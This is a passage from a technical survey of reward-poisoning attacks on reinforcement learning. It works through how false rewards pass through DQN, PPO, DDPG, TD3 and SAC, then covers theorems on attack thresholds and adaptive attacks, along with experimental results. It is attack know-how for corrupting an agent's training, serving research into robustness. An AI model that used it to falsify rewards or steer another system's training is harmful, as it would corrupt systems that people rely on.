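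The baseline reduces the noise that such an offset creates. If an attacker raises both returns at s1 by 100, which is what an offset of 1 per step adds in a continuing task at γ = 0.99, then with p = 0.5 and no baseline, REINFORCE moves the log-odds by +50.4 when the agent goes and −50.3 when it stops, instead of +0.405 and −0.3. The average is still 0.0525, but the spread is 143 times larger, so the learner needs about 20,000 times as many episodes to estimate that average as precisely. Once a critic has learned the offset, subtracting its estimate removes the extra noise. The critic may still learn such large values poorly, as DQN does.

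Some perturbations that differ between states also leave the choice unchanged. If the attacker adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state, the additions cancel along a path except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the advantages stay the same. In the chain, with Φ(s2) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the attacker adds 0.45 to the move from s1 and subtracts 0.5 from the move from s2. The value of going is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81, which is still 0.81.

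Such an attack uses a Δ of 0.5 and alters two of the three rewards on the path without changing the best policy. Its temporary effect depends on λ. Before the critic adapts, the advantage of going is 0.45 too high at λ = 0, about 0.02 too high at λ = 0.95, and correct at λ = 1.

A baseline doesn't remove an offset's effect on episode length. Schulman and colleagues added 0.2 per step to the reward of their walking biped. Without it, the penalties in the reward might have taught the biped to fall over to end the episode as quickly as possible. An attacker who subtracts 0.2 from every reward would remove this protection.

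### Clipping and normalising in PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define PPO's clipping rule through the ratio ρ, the new probability of an action divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage stops pulling on the policy once its probability has risen by 20%. An action with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

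This rule limits the probability ratio, whatever the size of the advantage. False advantages of −0.1 and −100 both stop lowering an action's probability at ρ = 0.8, so an enormous false reward may change that probability little more in one batch than a moderate one does. The attacker can continue in the next batch, though. If every batch reaches the limit, the probability of going falls from 0.95 to 0.76, then to 0.61 and 0.49. This switch away from going takes three batches, or 6,144 steps at the batch size of 2,048 used in the paper's robot tests. Dilution in DQN's buffer can delay the same switch by 864,000 steps.

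PPO's clipping rule slows the effect of false bonuses on rare actions more than that of false penalties on common ones. If "stop" has a probability of 0.05 at the start of a batch, a false bonus stops raising it once it reaches 0.06. At that rate, "stop" would need 13 batches to pass 0.5, unless the samples of "go" also raise its probability.

Clipping also does nothing in some cases. At the start of each round of updates, ρ is 1 for every action, so a huge false advantage enters the first step at full weight. Later, updates from other samples may move the policy the wrong way for that advantage, for example by raising the probability of an action with a large negative advantage. PPO then leaves the term unclipped, because it ignores changes in ρ only when they would improve the objective.

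Many PPO implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a step that the 2017 paper does not mention. Suppose that 2,048 advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker raises one of them by 100. The variance rises to about 1 + 100²/2,048 = 5.9 and the standard deviation to 2.42, so normalisation shrinks all the other advantages to about 41% of their former size.

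A single false reward usually has a larger effect than this, because it also changes the advantages of the steps before it. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a reward that is 100 too high late in the batch shrinks the advantages it doesn't reach to about 15% of what they would otherwise be. If the program normalises each minibatch of 64 separately, raising one entry by 100 shrinks the other 63 in its minibatch to about 8% but doesn't affect other minibatches.

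Normalisation divides all the advantages in a batch by the same number, so the false advantage dominates as much as before. This prevents one very large step, but the resulting step contains less information from the true rewards. Adam, PPO's usual optimiser, adapts its step size to recent gradients and may partly compensate for this.

Normalisation can also strengthen a small false preference. If the choice at s1 is the only thing that varies in a batch and the critic is accurate, dividing by the standard deviation gives a difference of −0.033 the same weight as one of 0.21. REINFORCE's slow reversal then disappears. (Some methods for language models normalise rewards within a group of answers and share these sensitivities.)

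A false reward also affects the critic's loss, the squared difference between V(s) and its target. A difference of 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as a difference of 1. If the policy and the critic share a network, as the 2017 paper allows, this gradient changes the policy's internal features too, and the clipping of ρ does not apply to it. With separate networks, the critic can influence the policy only through later advantages. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) mentions a clipped value loss as an alternative to the squared one.

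### What remains after PPO discards the batch

PPO made ten passes over each batch in the robot tests and three on Atari. When an attack stops, the next batch contains only true rewards, so the remaining effects are in the critic and the policy.

In the chain, the critic's error fades quickly once the attack ends. After a long attack, V(s3) is 0.7 and V(s2) is 0.63. The first true final reward is 0.3 above the estimate, and with λ = 0.95 this raises the estimated value of going from 0.567 to 0.786. This exceeds the 0.6 for stopping, so the first clean batch already favours going if it contains any episodes that reach the end. With λ = 0, the estimated value of going stays at 0.567 until the critic changes.

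The policy is the greater problem because it determines whether such episodes occur. The average REINFORCE update contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny when the agent almost never goes. Returning to p = 0.5 takes about 41 times as many updates from p = 0.001 as from p = 0.05.

An entropy bonus limits this effect. PPO's Atari version adds 0.01 times the policy's entropy to the objective. With exact advantages, the attacked agent's probability of going would then settle at about 3.6% instead of continuing towards zero. The robot tests used no such bonus, but a policy with continuous actions still explores as long as its randomness does not shrink too far.

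An attacker cannot fully predict how the changed policy will affect later data. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, point out that the attacker can alter only the current batch, while the resulting policy determines what the next batch contains. In their example, the attacker lures the agent to an action with a lower immediate reward, but the action leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the agent. They limit both the number of iterations the attacker can poison and the total change within each iteration, which suits a learner that updates from whole batches.

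### DDPG and the slope of the critic

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, adapted DQN to continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. In their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor network μ(s) outputs a single action for each state. The critic learns Q(s, a) from a replay buffer with the target

y = r + γ Q_target(s′, μ_target(s′))

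and the actor's parameters θ move in the direction

∇_a Q(s, a) ∇_θ μ(s), with a = μ(s)

The reward appears only in the critic's target. The first factor in the actor's update is the slope of Q at the current action, which shows whether a slightly larger or smaller action would have a higher value. A false reward therefore changes the actor's update in a given state only if it changes that slope.

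In a task with one state, one step and a true reward of 1 − a² for action a, the best action is 0. If the attacker adds 0.4 to every reward, the slope of the reward with respect to a stays the same, so the actor still settles at 0. If the attacker adds 0.4a, the slope becomes −2a + 0.4, and the actor settles at 0.2, where the true reward is 0.04 below its maximum.

Small perturbations can change the slope because the agent mostly explores close to its current action. If it tries two actions 0.1 apart, a false difference of 0.1 between their rewards implies a slope of 1. The true slope reaches 1 only at a distance of 0.5 from the best action.

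A large bonus may have no effect on DDPG if it applies only to actions far from the actor's current one. Suppose the actor outputs 0 and the attacker adds 2 to the reward for all actions above 0.8. The best action under the false reward is then just above 0.8, and a version of DQN with a fine grid of actions would choose it as soon as it had learned the values. But if DDPG's critic represents the bonus accurately, its slope at 0 is still zero. The actor moves only if exploration noise reaches the bonus and the critic's network smooths the jump into a slope that extends down to 0, and neither is certain.

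In DQN, the max operator passes a false bonus back to earlier states as soon as the bonus makes an action the best one. DDPG's critic target instead uses the target actor's current action, so a bonus on a different action raises the values of earlier states only after the actor has shifted toward that action. A false penalty on the current action lowers those values even if the actor doesn't change. DQN's max would limit the fall by switching to the second-best action, but DDPG has no such limit until the actor moves away. In DDPG, a false penalty on the agent's current action therefore spreads more easily than a false bonus on an action it doesn't take.

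Both target networks follow the trained networks gradually. After each update, the new target weights are τ times the current weights plus 1 − τ times the old target weights. Lillicrap and colleagues noted that this delays the spread of value estimates, but they found that learning was very poor in many tasks without target networks.

### Two critics with the same false data in TD3

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that DDPG's critic overestimates values. The actor seeks out actions that the critic rates too highly, and the next targets are then based on those ratings. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates:

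y = r + γ min(Q₁_target(s′, a′), Q₂_target(s′, a′))

Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates helps when the critics make different errors. If each is off by +1 or −1, independently and with equal chance, the lower estimate is too high only when both errors are +1, which happens one time in four. But a false reward is part of r, which is outside the minimum, and both critics learn from the same target y. If the attacker always adds 0.3, both estimates end up 0.3 too high, and so does their minimum. Fujimoto and colleagues noted that even critics with separate targets are not fully independent if they share a replay buffer.

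The minimum can affect the timing if one critic learns a false reward before the other. It then holds back a false bonus until both estimates have risen, but passes on a false penalty as soon as one has fallen. Both critics train on the same batches, so the gap should usually be small, except where data are scarce. (This disagreement can itself guide an attacker, as in the attack on SAC by Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *When Critics Disagree*.)

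Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with low value estimates, so underestimates do not spread through its updates. This is a good argument when the errors are accidental, but it is less reassuring under attack, because an attacker who lowers the estimated value of a good action wants the agent to avoid it.

Another part of TD3 does weaken certain false bonuses. The action a′ in the target is the target actor's output plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5. This averages the critic over nearby actions, so a narrow peak affects the target less. If the attacker places a bonus on a range of actions only 0.1 wide, centred on the actor's output, the noisy action falls inside that range about 20% of the time, so only about that share of the bonus reaches earlier states. The critic still learns the full bonus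 in the state where the agent receives it. A bonus on every action within 0.5 of the actor's output would reach earlier states reduced only by the discount.

TD3 updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its errors before the actor uses it. But the extra training does not correct a false reward. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of future rewards minus the remaining TD errors. A perturbation δ to the reward enters the same sum, so as training shrinks the TD errors, the critic fits the false reward more closely.

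The delay is also short. With τ = 0.005, a target network lags about 200 of its own updates behind, or about 400 critic updates in TD3. A reward's effect would take roughly 800 critic updates to move two steps along a chain, if the critic kept pace. The replay buffer probably causes a longer delay, as it does in DQN. In TD3's tests, the buffer kept every transition and the learner drew 100 per step, so in a run of a million steps it would use a reward from step 10,000 about 460 times and one from step 900,000 about 11 times.

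An actor and a critic can also amplify each other's errors. *Warm-Start Actor-Critic* (2023) notes that errors from both updates carry forward and may grow as they accumulate. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the interaction on a simulated hopping robot. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged to similar levels whether the target networks were updated quickly or slowly. When the policy learned from the critic, fast target updates made the estimates diverge. A false reward could start the same kind of loop, although neither paper tests an attack.

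### Reward against entropy in SAC

Like TD3, SAC uses two critics, but its actor outputs probabilities. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, write the actor's loss as the average of

α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a)

where Q is the lower of the two critics' estimates and the temperature α sets the weight of entropy. For each state, the best policy makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). An equal shift in the values of all actions cancels, while a difference between two values changes the policy smoothly.

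We can apply this rule to the chain by using a discrete-action version of SAC. The agent has no choice at s2 or s3, so the entropy bonus there is zero, and the values of "go" and "stop" are the same as before. The table below shows how often the agent chooses "go" under each reward, and how much true return it loses because of the attack.

| Temperature α | Goes under the true reward | Goes under the attack | True return lost |
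|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 4% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 89% | 42% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 55% | 49% | 0.01 |

A high temperature makes SAC less sensitive to the false reward, but also to the true one. At α = 1, the agent loses 0.09 of its possible return even without an attack. The protection may also disappear after training. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluate their agents with the policy's mean action instead of a random draw from the policy. The nearest equivalent in the chain is to take the more probable action, which under the attack is "stop" at all three temperatures.

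Scaling every reward down or up changes the best policy for SAC, though not for a method that only maximises return. If an attacker halves every reward while α is fixed at 0.1, the SAC agent goes 74% of the time instead of 89%. In their first SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues varied the reward scale on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck because it explored too little. An attacker could cause either problem by rescaling all the rewards, without favouring any particular action.

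The later version of SAC corrects this by adjusting the temperature α during training, lowering it when the policy's entropy is above a chosen target and raising it when the entropy is below. If the attacker halves all rewards, α also falls by half, and the agent again goes 89% of the time.

The same adjustment does harm when an attack reverses a preference. Suppose the target is the entropy of the choice at s1 when the agent goes 89% of the time. As the critic learns the false final reward, the probability of going falls to 42%. The choice now has more entropy than the target, so α drops from 0.1 to about 0.016. With a lower α, the policy follows the small false preference for stopping more strongly, and the agent goes only 11% of the time. The loss in true return rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The damage from the falling α can continue after the critic's estimates have stopped changing.

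### The algorithms compared

The table compares the algorithms in their usual forms. An "equal shift" is a false reward that changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The delays assume that the false rewards continue. Except for DQN's and TD3's settings, the entries come from the update rules, not from measurements under attack.

| Algorithm | How the false reward reaches the policy | Delay for earlier decisions | What remains after the attack | What the algorithm absorbs or limits |
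|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Through the Q-values | One target copy per step back, plus dilution in the buffer | Stored rewards and Q-values | Large single errors, and penalties on actions that the agent already avoids |
| REINFORCE | Directly, through the returns | None within the episode, but the policy shifts gradually | The policy and its reduced exploration | Equal shifts on average, though they add noise |
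| PPO | Directly, through the advantages, and later through the critic | None for nearby decisions; critic updates for distant ones | The critic, the policy and its reduced exploration | Equal shifts once the critic has learned them, and large policy changes within one batch |
| DDPG | Through the critic's slope at the current action | Gradual target updates, dilution in the buffer and actor updates | Stored rewards, critic and actor | Equal shifts, and often bonuses far from the current action |
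| TD3 | Through the slope of one of two critics | As in DDPG, with actor and target updates half as frequent as critic updates | Stored rewards, both critics and actor | As in DDPG, and most of a narrow bonus on its way to earlier states |
| SAC | Through the lower of two critics, weighed against entropy | As in DDPG, followed by any change in temperature | Stored rewards, both critics, actor and temperature | Equal shifts, and changes of scale if the temperature adjusts |

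## What theorems say about when manipulation can succeed

The update rules show how a false reward affects the policy, but not how large it must be to change the policy permanently. Theorems establish this for small or highly structured tasks, mostly for learners that store a separate value for each state and action. The theorems differ in what they assume the attacker can do and in how they measure the amount of manipulation.

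### A fixed false reward

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies non-adaptive attacks on Q-learning. Its agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, which only reverses the signs. The paper calls the attacks stealthy because a false cost that never changes for a given state and action is hard to detect. If the false costs are bounded and the learning rate shrinks in the usual way, Q-learning still converges with probability 1 to the correct values for the false costs.

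If each reward changes by at most Δ, each Q-value changes by at most Δ/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an error of Δ at every future step. The attacker therefore cannot impose its target policy if this sum is smaller than the distance from the true Q-values to the nearest Q-values that would produce that policy. Huang and Zhu use the term "robust region" for the range of false rewards where this holds.

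In the chain, "go" is worth 0.21 more than "stop", so the attacker must move at least one of the two values by 0.105 to reverse their order. With γ = 0.9, the robust region therefore covers changes of up to 0.0105 per reward. If the attacker lowers all three rewards on the path to the end by Δ and raises the reward for stopping by Δ, the values become 0.81 − 2.71Δ and 0.6 + Δ, so stopping wins once Δ exceeds 0.057. The general bound of 0.0105 is about five times smaller than this true limit of 0.057 because it is calculated for errors that accumulate forever, while an episode in the chain lasts at most three steps.

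Huang and Zhu also give an exact condition. Let r̃ be the false reward and V†(s) the value of state s under r̃ if the agent follows the target policy. Q-learning ends with the target policy if and only if

r̃(s, a) + γ E[V†(s′)] < V†(s)

for every state s and every action a that the target policy does not take there. A single departure from the target policy must never pay. If the attacker alters only the final reward in the chain, the condition becomes 0.81 r̃ < 0.6, so the final reward must fall below 0.741. This is the cut of about 0.26 from the first example.

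An attacker who knows the task can use this condition to compute the smallest sufficient attack, which depends on how size is measured. To minimise the largest change to any reward, the attacker shifts all four rewards in the chain by slightly more than 0.057. To alter as few state-action pairs as possible, it changes only one reward, at s1, by slightly more than 0.21. Huang and Zhu show that if size is the square root of the summed squared changes, finding the smallest attack is a convex problem, which standard software solves easily. Minimising the number of altered pairs is a harder, combinatorial problem. Attacks on recorded data solve similar problems with access to the full dataset.

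An attacker may need to falsify rewards in only a few states. Huang and Zhu derive a test for whether a set of states is enough, using only the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If the set passes, an attacker who can falsify rewards there without limit can impose the target policy whatever the true rewards are. In the chain, s3 alone passes for the target "stop", because the attacker can lower the final reward until stopping is better. A set fails if the target action and an alternative lead to it equally often and equally soon, because false rewards there then change the values of both actions by the same amount.

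### Limits on any attack within a per-step bound

Under the adaptive attacks of Zhang and colleagues, Q-learning may never converge, but its values eventually stay within the same distance, Δ/(1 − γ), of the true optimal values Q*. The proof compares the attacked agent with an imaginary agent that takes the same path but receives r_t + Δ at every step. The attacked agent's values never exceed the imaginary agent's, which converge to Q* + Δ/(1 − γ). Subtracting Δ instead gives the lower bound. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks over time.

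Three thresholds for Δ follow from the gaps between Q-values:

- Δ1 is (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. Below it, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy.
- Δ2 is (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the best action that the attacker would accept. Below it, the attacker cannot enforce the whole target policy in the long run, although the agent may not settle on the optimal policy either.
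- Δ3 is (1 + γ)/2 times the same largest gap. Above it, a non-adaptive attack exists that enforces the target policy on all but a finite number of steps.

Δ3 is always (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ2, a factor of 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99. Between the two thresholds, the theorems don't determine whether manipulation can succeed.

The table compares them with the smallest successful non-adaptive attack in two cases, the chain and a task with one state and two actions. In the second case, both actions return to the same state, and the better action is worth 1 more than the attacker's target.

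| Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Single state, gap of 1 | Chain, gap of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Δ1 and Δ2 (attack impossible below) | 0.05 | 0.0105 |
| Smallest successful non-adaptive attack | 0.5 | 0.057 |
| Δ3 (attack possible above) | 0.95 | 0.20 |

In the single-state task, the attacker succeeds by lowering the better reward and raising the other by slightly more than 0.5 each. Δ1 is ten times smaller because it allows for one action to be at its upper limit while the other is at its lower limit. That cannot happen under a fixed attack on this task, since both actions lead to the same future. Δ3 is nearly twice as large as necessary because it is based on an inefficient attack. It is designed to keep Q-values close to the original ones, so it raises the target action's reward by about 0.95 and lowers the other action's by only about 0.05.

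Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers can make learning more robust by choosing rewards that leave large gaps between good and bad actions. For example, multiplying every reward by ten raises Δ1 tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's bound does not grow with the rewards. If an attack stays below Δ1, the agent eventually learns the right policy, but the theorem does not limit how long this takes, so the attack could still spoil a training run of fixed length.

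### Why adaptive attacks can be faster

Above Δ3, the remaining question is how long the attack takes. Zhang and colleagues measure this by counting the steps on which the agent's Q-values do not yet produce the target policy. Their bound for the non-adaptive attack depends on how long the agent needs to try every action in every state, a time that can grow exponentially with the number of states.

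Their test case, a line of five states, shows why. The agent moves left or right, loses 0.1 per move and earns 1 at the goal on the right. The attacker wants it to run into the wall at the left end and to move right everywhere else. The agent starts next to the goal, and a reward that teaches it to move right also keeps it away from the left end. If 10% of its moves are random, it goes left only 5% of the time. It then takes 8,040 steps on average to reach the left end: 20 to get one state to the left, 400 to get to the next and 7,620 to get to the last. Each further state would multiply the wait by about 19. In 1,000 simulated runs with Δ = 0.2, the non-adaptive attack took 9,430 steps on average.

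An adaptive attacker can first lead the agent to the left end and teach it the way back later. The *fast adaptive attack* of Zhang and colleagues does this one target state at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the start. Each time the agent visits a state, the attacker picks a reward that puts the Q-value of the chosen action just above or just below those of the other actions. These temporary preferences steer the agent to the first target state, where the attacker teaches it the desired action. The attacker then moves on to the next target without disturbing the first. The farthest-first order matters because a state that already has its final action might otherwise block the route to a later target.

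For grid-like tasks, the cost bound for this attack is polynomial in the number of states, but only if the attacker has few target states. With two actions and 10% random moves, each additional target state multiplies one term of the bound by 20, so the bound stays polynomial only if the number of targets grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. Δ must also be large enough that the attacker never has to shrink a perturbation to stay within it. Changing a Q-value by 0.2 in one update takes a perturbation of about 0.22 at the learning rate of 0.9 used in the experiments, but 2 at a rate of 0.1.

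On the five-state line, the adaptive attack needed 30.4 steps on average with Δ = 1. Zhang and colleagues then treated the attack itself as a reinforcement learning problem and used TD3 to reduce this to 13 steps. These figures are not directly comparable with the 9,430 steps, because Δ was five times as large here. But a larger Δ helped non-adaptive attacks only slightly, even after TD3 had optimised them. Adaptive attacks lost their advantage at Δ = 0.1. On lines of 3 to 12 states with Δ = 2, the number of steps needed grew exponentially with the number of states for the best non-adaptive attack they found and linearly for the adaptive ones.

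In four tests on longer lines and a 10 × 10 grid, TD3 never found an adaptive attack that achieved all the target actions unless it started from the hand-designed attack. With that start, it enforced the harder of the two grid targets in about 500 steps instead of 1,000. All these experiments used a constant learning rate, which the theorems on Q-learning's limits do not cover, so they show that attacks can succeed within 100,000 steps, not that the effect is permanent.

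Zhang and colleagues tested one deep learner, a DQN that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart. The attacker's goal was to make the agent perform as badly as possible. The true reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls. A simple attack subtracts 1.1 from each reward, so the agent loses 0.1 per step and is better off with short episodes. An adaptive attack trained with TD3 ruined the agent's performance much faster. To keep the attacker's problem small, the experimenters froze all but the last layer of the Q-network. The test therefore shows that an adaptive attack can work faster than a simple one against a DQN, but it provides little evidence about how much harder attacks become on larger tasks when the whole network learns.

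### Attacks that become free once they work

Zhang and colleagues measure attacks in a way that puts no penalty on falsifying rewards, even if the attacker falsifies every one forever. In the single-state task, the attack with Δ just above 0.5 has to raise the target action's reward every time the agent takes it. Other theorems address whether the summed size of the attacker's changes can grow more slowly than the number of episodes, N. For that, the attacker must leave the rewards unchanged whenever the agent takes the target action. In the single-state task, it must then lower the higher reward by more than 1, twice the earlier threshold of 0.5.

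Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such attacks on learners with low regret. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always following the best policy, and for good algorithms in small tasks it grows roughly as √N. If the false rewards make the target policy best by a clear margin, each departure from it adds to the regret, so the learner cannot depart much more than √N times. The attacker needs to change rewards only at those departures. Rangi and colleagues show that if the false rewards can be any size, the attacker can enforce any target policy with a total reward change of about √N, without knowing the task or the algorithm.

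The result changes if every reported reward must lie between 0 and 1. Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who never alters the reward of an action in the target policy then cannot induce some target policies. In the chain, for example, the target is "stop", and the reward for the move from s1 to s2 is already 0, the lowest value allowed. Only one move is available from each of s2 and s3, so those moves belong to every policy and the attacker cannot alter their rewards. The value of "go" therefore stays at 0.81, above the 0.6 for "stop". Without the limit, the attacker could report −0.3 for the first move and reduce the value of "go" to 0.51.

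Reward clipping imposes such a limit in practice, but it only helps if the range is narrow. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 would leave the −0.3 unchanged.

An attacker who can also replace the agent's actions can overcome the limit. Whenever the agent chooses "go", the attacker carries out "stop" instead and reports a reward of 0, so "go" appears to end the episode and earn nothing. Rangi and colleagues prove that combining the two kinds of manipulation can enforce any target policy with total manipulation of about √N, although neither kind always suffices alone. No attack with a total of lower order than √N can succeed against every learner, because an existing algorithm designed for corrupted data withstands all such attacks.

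The impossibility result depends heavily on which rewards the attacker may not change. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues forbid changes only in states that the target policy visits. An agent that follows the target policy stops at s1 and never reaches s3, so the attacker may lower the final reward. Under this criterion, the attacker can impose "stop" in the chain with rewards between 0 and 1.

### When actions share features

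In the tasks so far, an attacker can change the value of one action without affecting the reward estimates for others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear MDPs, where this is not always possible. A linear MDP describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called its features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the transition probabilities also depend on them linearly. Because the learner estimates one set of weights from all its data, a false reward for one action changes its estimates for every action with similar features.

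To impose a target policy, an attacker looks for false reward weights that give the target action the largest possible lead, ε*, over every other action in each state that the policy visits. The false weights must leave the target actions' rewards in those states unchanged, and their length must not exceed √d. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attack can succeed at a cost that grows more slowly than N if and only if ε* is positive. Standard software can compute ε* because the problem is a convex quadratic program.

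Because the attack leaves rewards unchanged when the agent follows the target policy, the attacker has to intervene only when the agent departs from it. A learner with total regret R under the false rewards can depart from the target policy in at most R/ε* episodes. If ε* = 0.1 and the regret after 10,000 episodes is 200, the attacker has to intervene in at most 2,000 of them, and in a shrinking share as training goes on.

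A task is "intrinsically robust" for a given target if ε* is zero or negative. In a one-step example with a single feature, the attacker's target action has a feature value of 0.5 and a reward of 0.3, while a better action has a feature value of 1 and a reward of 0.6. Each reward is the feature value times a weight of 0.6. If the attacker leaves the target's reward at 0.3, the weight must stay at 0.6, so the better action's reward also stays at 0.6 and ε* is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

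Suppose the attacker reports −1 for the better action anyway. A learner that fits one weight by least squares will rank the target action higher only if that weight is negative. Every true reward for the target action raises the weight, which stays negative only while the better action makes up more than 13% of the data. The learner therefore keeps returning to the better action, and the attacker has to keep falsifying a fixed share of the rewards.

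Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also construct a black-box attack that first estimates the task from the learner's data. The amount of manipulation it needs grows as N^(3/4), up to constants and logarithms, if several conditions on the data and the learner hold. If this attack finds no solution, the task may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

### Predictions for learned representations

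Deep reinforcement learning tasks are rarely linear in any features known in advance. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, an algorithm built on SAC, to learn neural-network features in which each task is approximately linear. They computed ε* for the learned version, labelled it vulnerable or robust, and attacked two learners that used it, LSVI-UCB (a standard algorithm for linear MDPs) and a version of CTRL. The target behaviours included a simulated cheetah running backwards, a car climbing the wrong hill and a pendulum held out sideways.

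The experiments tested the labels on 200 learned versions, half labelled vulnerable and half robust, with up to 20,000 episodes each. One measure was whether the attacker's total changes levelled off compared with a straight line fitted to the start of training. The other was whether the victim showed the behaviour the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of cases in which the outcome matched the label.

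| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: attacker's behaviour appeared | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: attacker's behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The agreement is high, but the labels apply to learned versions of a task, not to the task itself. CTRL produces different features in each run, and the experimenters stopped training early and tuned its settings until they had enough vulnerable and robust versions. The same Half-Cheetah task therefore appears as both. The paper concludes that ε* predicts attack success in the original environments, but the evidence better supports its other statement, that the original, non-linear task may have no such guarantee.

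Some robust versions may also be hard to learn from. In FrozenLake, a grid where the agent has to reach a gift, the attack counted as a failure only if the agent still reached the gift, so most victims had learned the true task. In the other three tasks, an agent that had learned nothing useful could also count as having resisted the attack.

A separate test on artificial linear MDPs measured how errors in the estimates affect the sign of ε*. Noise in the reward weights rarely changed the sign when ε* was clearly positive or negative. When ε* was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell from 94% at a low noise level to 60% at the highest. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even small errors in the features often did. This sensitivity to feature errors is a serious weakness for deep learning, where the features are estimates and keep changing during training.

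### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The bound of Δ/(1 − γ) relies on storing values separately, so that a Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a neural network's shared weights, an update can increase errors elsewhere, so keeping Δ below Δ1 does not guarantee that a DQN will learn the optimal policy. Even if it did, the guarantee would be weak, because Δ1 is only 0.0005 when γ = 0.99 and the smallest gap is 0.1.

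*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to Huang and Zhu's paper, extends part of the analysis to approximate values. For TD(λ), which estimates the value of a given policy, it bounds the error by a constant times the size of the attack and finds that the effect does not depend on λ. (In PPO, λ does affect how soon a false reward reaches the policy.) The TD(λ) bound covers only the values of a given policy, so it does not show which policy an agent will learn when its behaviour and estimates change together.

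The exploration assumptions are just as strong. The Q-learning results assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible when the states are screen images. The attacks of Rangi and of Aguilar Escamilla need little manipulation, but they rely on learners with proven low regret, and DQN, PPO and SAC have no such general guarantee. A deep learner might never discover the behaviour that the attacker rewards, in which case the attack would fail. The proofs also do not model the replay buffer or the target network.

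Huang and Zhu's exact condition carries over best to deep reinforcement learning because it identifies the optimal policy under the false reward without reference to any algorithm. It does not guarantee that PPO or SAC would find this policy.

The results also differ on where robustness comes from. For Zhang and colleagues, Δ1 depends only on the task's Q-value gaps and discount factor, but the Δ that a fast attack needs also depends on the learning rate. Rangi and colleagues derive an impossibility result from the task and its reward limits, but their lower bound on how much manipulation the attacker needs comes from a learner designed to resist corruption. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues attribute robustness to the geometry of the environment, independent of any special defence in the learner. However, their proof needs only one standard learner that resists, and that learner uses the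 shared features. In the one-feature example, a learner that kept a separate average for each action would switch to the target action after a few false reports and stay there. Both learners face the same task, so the feature-based learner is protected by its assumption that the two rewards are linked.

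## Experiments that run one attack against many algorithms

Huang and Zhu's condition doesn't establish whether DQN, PPO or SAC will find the policy that is best under a false reward. Xu and colleagues designed their attacks on the assumption that such algorithms usually will. Because the false reward function stays the same throughout training, a good algorithm should learn the false task as it would any other, and the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the agent uses.

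The assumption is that, with high probability, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy within the T steps of training and takes close to optimal actions on most of those steps. Theorems guarantee something like this for certain algorithms on small tasks. For deep learners, Xu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that, in practice, the common algorithms mostly take the action that currently looks best and explore with occasional random moves or added noise.

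### Three ways to choose the false reward

The simplest scheme, random perturbation, ignores what the agent does. At each step, with a fixed probability p, the attacker adds the same amount Δ to the reward. This adds pΔ per step on average, so it can change which policy is best only if episodes differ in length. To make a worse policy look better, Δ must have the right sign, and p|Δ| times the difference in episode length must exceed the difference in true return. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height and loses 1 for every step it takes. Dueling DQN still learned the best policies under negative perturbations, but did much worse as positive ones grew, because a positive offset makes slow episodes attractive. Xu and colleagues use random perturbation as a baseline for two more selective schemes.

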